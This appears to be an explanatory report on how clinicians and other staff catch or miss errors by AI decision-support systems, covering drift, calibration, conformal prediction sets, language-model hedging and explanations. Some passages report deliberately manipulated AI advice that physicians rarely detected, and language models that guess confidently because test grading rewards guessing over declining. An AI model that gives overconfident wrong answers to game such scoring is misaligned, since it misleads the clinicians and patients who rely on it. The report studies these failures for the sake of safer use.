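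The researchers had edited the recommendations by hand to control the errors. The AI was right nine times in the first block of ten recordings, six times in the second block, five times in the third and never in the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Making people judge for themselves before they see the AI's answer is a form of *cognitive forcing*, and the researchers expected it to help participants reject wrong recommendations.

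Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks they did better than the AI but were less accurate than the unaided answers that half of them had recorded, so the team did not beat both the person and the AI in any block. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so an accuracy of 58% means that participants accepted about four of the ten wrong recommendations on average.

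Few of the 48 participants noticed that the AI had become less reliable. After the experiment, 6 (12.5%) reported the decline without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. The second figure may overstate how many noticed, because the question was leading and the study had no comparison group whose AI stayed the same. Some people might have given the same answer about a steady system.

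In a block where every recommendation was wrong, participants' average trust in the AI was 3.03 on a five-point scale where 3 means neutral, down from 3.40.

Committing to an answer before seeing the system's recommendation did not help. In the last block, participants who did so were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. That gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error, because each group had 24 people and their scores varied widely. The result is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that it protects people from a failing system.

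As the system failed, the participants who judged first also became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers did not become less accurate over the experiment. Their confidence had dropped significantly by the third block, while their trust in the AI had dropped significantly only by the fourth.

Schlicker and colleagues list several limits. Participants could not see a patient or check vital signs. Reliability always fell in the same order, so its effect is hard to separate from fatigue or practice. In the last block, the AI's accuracy and the pictures changed together, so it is unclear which of the two affected the results. The decline was also much faster and deeper than most drift, which should have made it easier to notice. But each participant saw only 40 cases, and a doctor who uses a system every day would have far more chances to see a pattern.

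Staff can also miss deliberate sabotage. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint, not peer reviewed, in which 225 physicians were given written neurocritical care cases with AI advice attached. The researchers had deliberately steered some of the advice towards a harmful choice, and they reported that only 2 physicians detected the manipulation. This figure measures awareness that the system had gone wrong, not how many harmful suggestions the physicians accepted, because a physician could have rejected a suggestion as bad advice without suspecting that anyone had planted it.

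### What disagreement can reveal

When nobody tells a doctor which answers were right, the main sign of a failing AI is that she disagrees with it more often. This sign can be weak. For example, suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong.

| AI accuracy | Disagreements per 10 cases | Share of disagreements in which the doctor is right |
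|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.7 | 11% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 67% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 75% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 100% |

If the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, its errors quadruple, but the doctor sees only one or two extra disagreements in every ten cases, which chance can easily produce. Even with an AI that is 96% accurate, the doctor would disagree with it five or more times in about 10% of ten-case runs. A doctor would need to keep a tally over dozens of cases to be reasonably sure that the AI's accuracy had changed, and few people do that while treating patients.

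The last column shows why her response to a disagreement depends on how accurate she believes the AI is. If she believes it is 96% accurate, she should assume that she is wrong in eight out of nine disagreements. More disagreements will then make her doubt herself, even though the cause may be that the AI has got worse. The participants in the heart-sound experiment lost confidence in roughly this way.

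A less skilled doctor learns even less about the AI from how often they disagree. If she is right only half the time, she will disagree with it in half of all cases, however accurate it is. A reviewer therefore needs to be good at the task without the AI to notice from disagreements alone that the AI has become less accurate.

### Learning from outcomes

Staff sometimes learn what happened to a patient, which might help them notice that a system is faulty. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

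Recovery rates did not depend on the patients' labels. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates.

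| | Working drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug more often to the patients with the favourable label, and after 60 outcomes they still believed it worked better for those patients. In the experiment with the useless drug, they also believed the drug worked. Anonymous internet users had made the same mistakes in earlier experiments by the same research group.

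The physicians' own decisions made the AI's error harder to detect. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would treat about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover, compared with about 14 in the second. Anyone counting recoveries would think the AI was right, but the difference arose only because physicians withheld an effective drug from more patients in the second group. To discover the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which were the same for both labels.

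The useless drug posed a similar problem. A typical physician would treat 23 or 24 of the "high sensitivity" patients and see about 16 of them recover. The six or seven untreated patients recovered at the same rate, but a physician who didn't check them could think the drug was working. By following the AI's labels, physicians left themselves very few untreated patients for comparison.

In Vinas and colleagues' experiments, as in the heart-sound study, participants had much less information than a doctor normally has. They knew only each patient's label, treatment and outcome, so it was reasonable to start by following the label. The treatment rates also include the first few patients, when participants had nothing yet to learn from. The final ratings are better evidence that the physicians failed to learn, because they gave them after seeing every outcome. The researchers recruited participants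 through an online panel and relied on them to be truthful about being doctors.

Feedback in real hospitals is rarely this quick and complete. For staff to detect a faulty label from outcomes, someone has to collect the outcomes in one place and compare patients who received the same treatment.

### Errors that staff did correct

Staff in real workplaces sometimes do better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers who use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate further. For some calls, the system miscalculated inputs about the family's past contact with child welfare services and so displayed the wrong score. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong.

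The workers had information that did not depend on the score. The correct family history was still available in the data system, and they knew what the caller had said. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), they used their experience and outside information to send some low-scoring calls for investigation. Participants in the heart-sound study had no such independent information, because they judged the same recordings as the AI. The physicians in the drug experiments knew only the AI's label for a patient until they had decided on treatment.

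The type of error probably mattered as well. A record can contradict a wrong entry about a family's past, but if an AI reads a heart sound correctly and draws the wrong conclusion, there may be no record that contradicts it.

Independent information alone is not enough for staff to catch a system's errors. The nursing students in Morey's experiment could see vital signs and laboratory results, and could judge many of the cases well unaided, but misleading predictions still led them to misjudge cases. They were mostly beginners working through ten historical cases, whereas the call workers were doing their normal job with a real child at risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that call workers might behave differently in a laboratory with hypothetical calls. No study has varied these differences one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the different results.

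De-Arteaga and colleagues partly credit the workers' freedom to contradict the score. This freedom is necessary, but it cannot explain why the call workers did better than the experimental participants, who could also disagree with the AI without penalty.

Disagreeing can be far harder and riskier at work. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If she overrides it and the AI is right, the patient may come to harm. If she accepts the flag and it is wrong, the patient may undergo unnecessary treatment, but her decision is easier to defend.

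The child-welfare study also does not establish whether the workers knew that the scores were faulty. They may have weighed the call and the family's history as they always did, and given less weight to a score that did not fit. Staff can correct individual errors this way without realising that the system has a fault. Nobody then reports the fault, and the system keeps producing wrong scores.

Physicians have also overcome poor advice in an experiment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 US critical care physicians to decide how to support the circulation of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The AI used in the experiment had improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but performed much worse in complex cases, which were the only cases included.

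In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw a simple AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the AI, they would have done so in only 31.8%. Even if they kept every good recommendation, they must have replaced more than a third of the poor ones with an optimal treatment. Without advice, physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, so the poor recommendations do not appear to have made their choices worse.

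These physicians were specialists, and a recommended treatment plan is easier to adjust than a choice between "normal" and "abnormal" because a doctor can keep the sensible part and change the rest. The form of the advice also mattered. Physicians who saw a less prescriptive version chose an optimal treatment in only 42.9% of decisions.

Evidence from African primary care is more mixed. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators reviewed the advice that a language model gave to clinicians and considered 115 responses, or 7.8% of the total, potentially harmful. Clinicians appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. In some of those 48 cases, they may have recognised the danger, but in others they may have ignored the advice because they were busy or lacked the means to follow it.

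### Why people accept wrong outputs

*Anchoring* is the tendency to keep later judgements close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist who reads "pneumonia" before she looks at the X-ray may search for signs of pneumonia and pay less attention to everything else. Gaube and colleagues suggest that anchoring could explain their results, but they could not test this because everyone in their experiment received the advice before making a diagnosis.

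The heart-sound experiment partly tests whether anchoring is the main problem. If it were, the participants who judged before seeing the AI's recommendation should have resisted wrong recommendations better, but they did not. In the last block, where the AI was wrong every time, their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones, so some of them must have replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one. Anchoring cannot have distorted their initial judgements, because they made them before seeing the recommendation. Anchoring may still matter in other tasks, but something else led these participants to change correct answers.

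Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the stated accuracy of 96% led participants to overestimate the AI and doubt themselves. This would be a sensible response if the figure were true, as the calculation above shows. But the researchers call their explanation tentative, and their experiment did not test it because every participant saw the same figure. A proper test would give each group a different accuracy figure for the same system and compare how often the groups accepted the same wrong outputs.

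People also seem to defer to advice without being given an impressive figure. Vinas and colleagues told their physicians nothing about the AI's accuracy, and the labels still influenced them. In the experiment that measured how reliable physicians considered the AI, those who considered it more reliable were not significantly more influenced by its labels. In Gaube's experiment, radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but their diagnoses were no more accurate than when they thought it came from a colleague. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be a general readiness to accept advice, and people's stated opinions of AI seem to be a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice.

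A stated accuracy figure can also go out of date as the system drifts. If accuracy falls from 96% to 60% but the doctor in the table still relies on the old figure and defers to the system, she will give up the right answer in two out of three disagreements.

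## What should the system say about its own uncertainty?

A doctor can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which outputs to doubt, so an AI system could help her by attaching a confidence level to each one. The doctor in the earlier example, who is right 75% of the time, should usually accept an output she disagrees with when its confidence is 95%, and keep her own answer when it is 55%.

This advice is sound only if outputs marked 95% really are right 95% of the time.

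### Calibration

A system is calibrated if, at every confidence level, its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the outputs it marks as 80% likely to be right should be correct. To check this, an evaluator sorts past outputs into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that were correct. The table shows this comparison for a hypothetical system that gave each of 1,000 patients a diagnosis.

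| Average confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 56 | 56% | 1 |
| 65% | 100 | 62 | 62% | 3 |
| 75% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 5 |
| 85% | 200 | 156 | 78% | 7 |
| 95% | 400 | 344 | 86% | 9 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of diagnoses in it:

(100×1 + 100×3 + 200×5 + 200×7 + 400×9) ÷ 1,000 = 6.4 points

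Researchers usually write this as 0.064. The largest gap is in the top bin, where staff have the least reason to check, so the problem is worse than it sounds. The system got 56 of the 400 diagnoses in that bin wrong. A perfectly calibrated system would still have got 20 wrong, and all 20 would have appeared on the screen with 95% confidence.

Calibration alone is also not enough to make a confidence figure useful. The system in the table was right 75.8% of the time overall. If it had displayed 76% for every patient, its calibration error would have been close to zero, but nobody could have used the figure to find the wrong diagnoses. To help staff find errors, the system must tend to give right outputs higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of this is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A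 value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A system can be well calibrated across all patients but badly miscalibrated for some groups. Suppose it gives 400 diagnoses with 95% confidence and 380 of them, or 95%, are right. If 316 of the 320 younger patients received a right diagnosis but only 64 of the 80 older ones did, accuracy for older patients is 80%. A doctor on a geriatric ward would see one error in every five of these diagnoses. Drift can also make confidence figures inaccurate, as Kopanitsa found with the deterioration model.

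### A set of answers instead of one

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's single answer into a set of possible answers, and the size of the set shows how uncertain the model is. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard procedure, which a hospital could follow if it wanted the set to contain the right diagnosis for at least 90% of patients.

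The hospital first collects 99 patients whose true diagnoses it knows and whose records were not used to train the model. For each patient, it computes a *nonconformity score*, which measures how poorly the true diagnosis fits the model's prediction. The usual score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that diagnosis. The hospital ranks the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its cut-off. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis with a score no higher than the cut-off.

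If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives pneumonia 62%, heart failure 25% and every other diagnosis less than 10%, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives pneumonia 93%, the set contains only pneumonia.

The hospital uses the 90th score because the new patient brings the total to 100 cases. If she resembles the other 99, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off. With *n* calibration cases and an allowed error rate of *α*, the hospital takes the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

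This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, as long as the new cases and the calibration cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. Drift breaks this assumption. A poor model can also meet the guarantee by producing sets that are too long to be useful.

The guarantee holds on average across patients, not for each one. Of 1,000 patients, 700 might get a single diagnosis that is right for 665 of them (95%), while 300 get a longer set that contains the right one for only 235 (78%). The total is 900, which meets the 90% guarantee, but the sets are least reliable in the harder cases, where the doctor most needs them. Cresswell and colleagues warn that coverage may fall short on these cases. A hospital can compute a separate cut-off for each group of patients it knows to be different. *Conformal Risk Prediction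 for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites a study of skin images in which this maintained coverage across demographic groups.

The guarantee also averages over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn, but a hospital draws only one. With 99 cases, true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With only 9 cases, the cut-off is the largest score and the guarantee still holds, but one hospital in twenty would have coverage below 72%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee valid at any sample size may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration samples that are too small.

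A set of possible answers can include the right one even when the model's first choice is wrong. In four cancer classification tasks, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that the set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases that the model misclassified. For one breast cancer patient, the set listed three subtypes, which showed that she needed another laboratory test before treatment. In the other 20.3% of misclassified cases, any label a doctor chose from the set would have been wrong.

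A conformal prediction set does not show which of its members is most likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use such a set is "underdefined", whereas a calibrated probability can be used directly in a calculation of costs and benefits.

### Confidence from language models

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Developers can estimate the model's confidence from these probabilities, ask the model to state its confidence, or look at the hedges in its ordinary answers. They can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree.

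*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared two of these signals in a puzzle game. A person described a puzzle piece, and GPT-4.1 had to pick it out from 24 similar ones. It picked the right piece 53% of the time, but its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, with a calibration error of 0.44. When the researchers separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be the right one, its average confidence in its choice was 55% and the calibration error fell to 0.15.

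The improvement was almost entirely in calibration. The stated beliefs had an AUROC of 0.65 and the raw token probabilities 0.64, so neither separated right choices from wrong ones well. The model's stated uncertainty rose along with its errors as the person's descriptions became vaguer. But when the researchers added look-alike pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50% and stated uncertainty hardly moved, because the model chose a look-alike with nearly the same confidence. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had the same weakness.

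Users usually see only the wording of an answer, which is a weak guide to whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download, 142 factual questions. They asked each question first in full and then without a detail needed to answer it, such as the name of the chief in a question about his tribe. When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the full questions.

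Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). The models were no more likely to hedge a wrong answer when a missing detail had forced them to guess. The study did not include the largest developers' closed models, and it ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning. *MRI-Eval* (2026), which tested four models on questions about MRI scanners, found that hedging did not predict errors at all across 5,460 responses.

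When a model is asked how confident it is, its answer can be just as uninformative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, however good or bad their explanations were.

Repeated answers take extra time and computing power, but they can reveal uncertainty that the wording hides. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model three times for the birthday of one of the researchers and got three different wrong dates. Anyone who saw all three would have known not to trust them. Agreement can also show that a hedge is misplaced. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a model whose repeated answers were consistent and right, although phrases such as "not completely confident" made the answer look doubtful. But a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every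 time.

### Why models rarely decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues blame much of this behaviour on how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, as in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for mistakes.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 with no errors if it declines to answer the other 40, and about 64 with about 36 errors if it guesses. A developer who chooses between models by score alone would therefore choose the version that guesses, despite its errors.

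Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the great majority of popular tests use this kind of grading. They propose subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If the penalty is *L* points and the model's probability of being right is *c*, answering earns *c* − (1 − *c*)·*L* points on average, which is positive only if *c* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With 3 points the threshold is 75%, and with 9 points 90%.

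The researchers tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. This means that at the 90% threshold, more than one in ten of the answers they gave were wrong.

The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answered twice and declined if its answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who cared about the headline score would leave it out. When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score. This supports the argument about incentives, but the researchers did not retrain any model, so the experiment cannot show how much less a model would guess if developers graded it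 differently throughout. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in how people explain these errors.

Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't specify how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that declines to answer at 95% confidence and one that answers at 20% could both be following it. The right threshold depends on the job, because a wrong drug dose does far more harm than a wrong answer in a quiz. The employer knows better than the developer how much harm an error would do.

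### What people do with displayed confidence

Early experiments found that showing people an AI's confidence affects their decisions but does not necessarily improve them. *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), as summarised by Poelitz and colleagues, found that participants who saw a confidence score for each case accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. Warning people to rely on their own judgement helps only if they can judge that case well.

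*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) compared confident answers from a language model with hedged ones. Hedging made people less confident in the answers and less likely to accept them, but this does not by itself improve decisions.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between a model's confidence and users' belief in its answers. Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 members of the public to read recorded exchanges from the puzzle game and judge whether the AI had placed the right piece. Participants who saw only the AI's ordinary messages put the chance that it was right at 78% on average, but it was right in about 36% of these placements.

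Each participant saw one of five versions of the exchanges and chose whether to accept each placement or do something else, such as undo it or ask the AI to check.

| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's ordinary message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, with hedges on about half of the errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
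| The description, with hedges chosen by the AI's stated uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The ordinary message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the ordinary message, participants could not tell right placements from wrong ones. A precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged. The description let participants compare what the AI had done with what the person had asked for, though it included no estimate of confidence.

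In the third version, the researchers knew which placements were wrong and added hedges only to those. Acceptance of wrong placements fell by another 21 points, while acceptance of right ones fell by a small, statistically insignificant amount. No real system could do this, because it would have to identify all its own errors.

The fourth version used a signal that a real system could have, the spread of GPT-4.1's stated beliefs. The hedges fell on 29 wrong placements and 13 right ones. Participants accepted wrong placements 7 percentage points less often than with the description alone, and right ones 18 points less often. Neither difference was statistically significant, since each group had only about 42 people. Acceptance of hedged right placements dropped from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of unhedged wrong placements rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because participants found the lack of a hedge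 reassuring.

This was a harsh test of self-generated hedges because, on the placements the researchers chose, the model's stated beliefs had an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance at distinguishing wrong placements from correct ones. A more informative signal should help more, and the third version suggests how much. Participants also made hypothetical choices about somebody else's game.

Prediction sets did well in a randomised trial, mainly by helping people with cases that were easy for the model. Cresswell and colleagues recruited 450 members of the public for three tasks: recognising objects in photographs that appeared for a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal prediction set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer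 about equally often.

Participants with conformal sets were more accurate than the other two groups in every task. On the online comments, they scored 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for those who always saw three answers. The model alone scored 67.2%, so the sets improved people's accuracy without raising it above the model's. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. When the researchers made the sets longer, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

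The trial's main results do not separate prediction sets that contained the right answer from sets that did not. But participants with prediction sets tended to do worse than those with no help on objects that the model often misidentified, such as bandages and batteries. This indirectly suggests that people had trouble with poor advice. Participants also learned the right answer after each attempt, which staff seldom do.

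### Evidence from experts and professionals

Expert quiz players largely ignored the AI systems' confidence scores. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players formed teams and answered questions on their own before seeing two AI systems' answers, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. A researcher then watched recordings of the matches and noted what the teams cited when they revised an answer. They cited the scores in 2.2% of revisions, and 52.3% of those revisions were right, compared with 92.4% of revisions based on the players' own knowledge.

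The players had good reason to ignore the scores, because different developers had built the systems and the scores were not comparable. In one match, one system gave a wrong answer with 93% confidence while the other gave the right answer with 87%. Teams instead relied mostly on whether the two systems agreed. They switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both systems gave it, but only 45% of the time when only one did. Agreement also misled teams that were initially right. They switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer. The study did not vary the scores experimentally, so it cannot show how well-calibrated scores would have affected the teams' decisions.

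Professionals have asked for signals of uncertainty. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." There is much more evidence that doctors want these signals than evidence of what they would do with them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, lists certainty signals among several features that influenced whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but it does not isolate their effect.

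Two clinical studies show the problem that displaying the AI's confidence would have to solve. Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy. The developers plan to add certainty cues to a later version. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of disease in the gullet. Those who changed a right decision because of wrong AI advice tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessments were often unstable in the same cases. An accurate warning could still have left these doctors unsure what to do, as in Zhang's experiment. But doctors can often order another test or ask a colleague, which participants in most experiments cannot do.

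Interviews suggest that professionals will also interpret the same signals differently. Among the nurse-scheduling specialists who tried a prototype in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), some distrusted the AI because a planning error could harm patients, while one was "not skeptical at all". One participant felt more confident by the third attempt, but this doesn't show that the participant made better decisions.

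### The cost of frequent hedging

A hedge warns staff that the AI's output may be wrong, but like the ward alarm, it can be a false alarm. Poelitz and colleagues calculated what would happen if a model hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its usual level. The rule would flag 57% to 68% of wrong placements, depending on the model, but also 41% to 48% of right ones.

Suppose a system with a signal of that quality is right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 outputs, it would hedge roughly 60 of the 100 wrong ones and 400 of the 900 right ones. Only about 13% of the hedged outputs would be wrong, compared with 10% of all outputs. Staff who checked every hedged output would review 460 and still miss 40 errors. Busy staff would soon learn to ignore the hedges, as operators do with alarms that are usually false.

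Raising the threshold would reduce needless hedges, but more errors would go unflagged. Reducing both requires a signal that better separates right outputs from wrong ones. Recalibrating the confidence scores does not improve that separation. In the puzzle game, recalibration cut the calibration error of the token probabilities from 0.44 to 0.16, but their AUROC, which measures the separation, fell slightly from 0.64 to 0.62.

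Declining to answer also has a downside. When Sadi and colleagues removed a detail from their questions, the models' requests for clarification kept the share of prompts that ended in a wrong answer about the same (34.5% compared with 38.5%), but the share that ended in a right answer fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. Much of that loss is recoverable if the user can supply the missing detail, so asking a specific question is often better than guessing or refusing. In the puzzle game, GPT-5 asked such questions on 16.7% of turns, and about twice as often when the recorded AI player had chosen the wrong piece as when it had chosen the right one. GPT-4.1 asked on only 3.5% of turns.

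A more specific hedge also gives staff something to check. Some participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used uncertainty marks on individual words as an "attention guide" to the parts of an answer that needed checking, although others did not understand where the figures came from. A nurse can do little with "62% confidence", but if she reads "the latest blood result is 14 hours old", she knows to order a new one. She can also confirm the result's age in the patient's record, and it does not depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability.

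## Do explanations help staff catch errors?

Developers often attach an explanation to an AI system's output so that staff can judge the reasons as well as the answer. This would help if wrong outputs usually came with visibly bad reasons. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did about as well without explanations as with them, but researchers use the word "explanation" for several different things.

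### One wrong output, four explanations

Suppose an AI system recommends amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, for a woman with pneumonia who is allergic to penicillin. The allergy box on her admission form is blank because nobody asked her about allergies, but a letter elsewhere in her file describes a severe reaction.

The system might show which inputs affected its output, such as the patient's fever, blood results and a shadow on the X-ray. The doctor can confirm that these are real and fit pneumonia. She learns nothing about the allergy, because the list includes only information the system used.

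Another system might show similar past cases, such as three patients with comparable readings who recovered on amoxicillin. The doctor can check how closely they resemble her patient. None of them was allergic, but she will probably notice that only if she is already thinking about allergies.

A language model could write a rationale such as "Amoxicillin is the usual first choice here, and the patient has no known allergies." The doctor could check the claim about allergies, but she would have to search the file herself. The rationale may also reassure her that somebody has already looked.

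If the system gives the doctor evidence she can check, the words "no known allergies" link to the admission form. She opens it, sees an empty box and asks the patient. This takes less than a minute, although the link doesn't lead her to the letter.

Links to the records would not help if the system had read them all correctly but mistaken heart failure for pneumonia.

### Two older experiments

In most of the early studies that seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, the AI was much more accurate than its users, so anything that made users agree with it more often would have raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore tested an AI that was about as accurate as its users.

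The 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw highlighted passages in the reviews, or short written arguments for the exam answers.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. They scored 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations brought no significant improvement on any of the three tasks.

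Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. This often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the averages stayed similar. On the book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and so learned to rely on it less.

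Even when a person chose which passages to highlight in the beer reviews, participants were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. But more of them found the AI's help useful (70% compared with 57%). An employer who judged the explanations by whether staff liked them would therefore be misled about their effect on accuracy.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested AI explanations on 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They assessed two cases without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, which highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

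| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% baseline, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have helped a little, but they did not undo the harm the models caused.

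The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of these cases. A biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. For a patient without pneumonia, its explanation highlighted the bones, whose density reflects age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. To catch the error from the explanation, a clinician had to know that the highlighting showed what the model had relied on, and realise that bones were poor evidence of pneumonia. She then had to work out what was wrong with the patient.

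Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they tested classifiers that did not write their own reasons or cite sources. However, some hospital tools still use this type of explanation.

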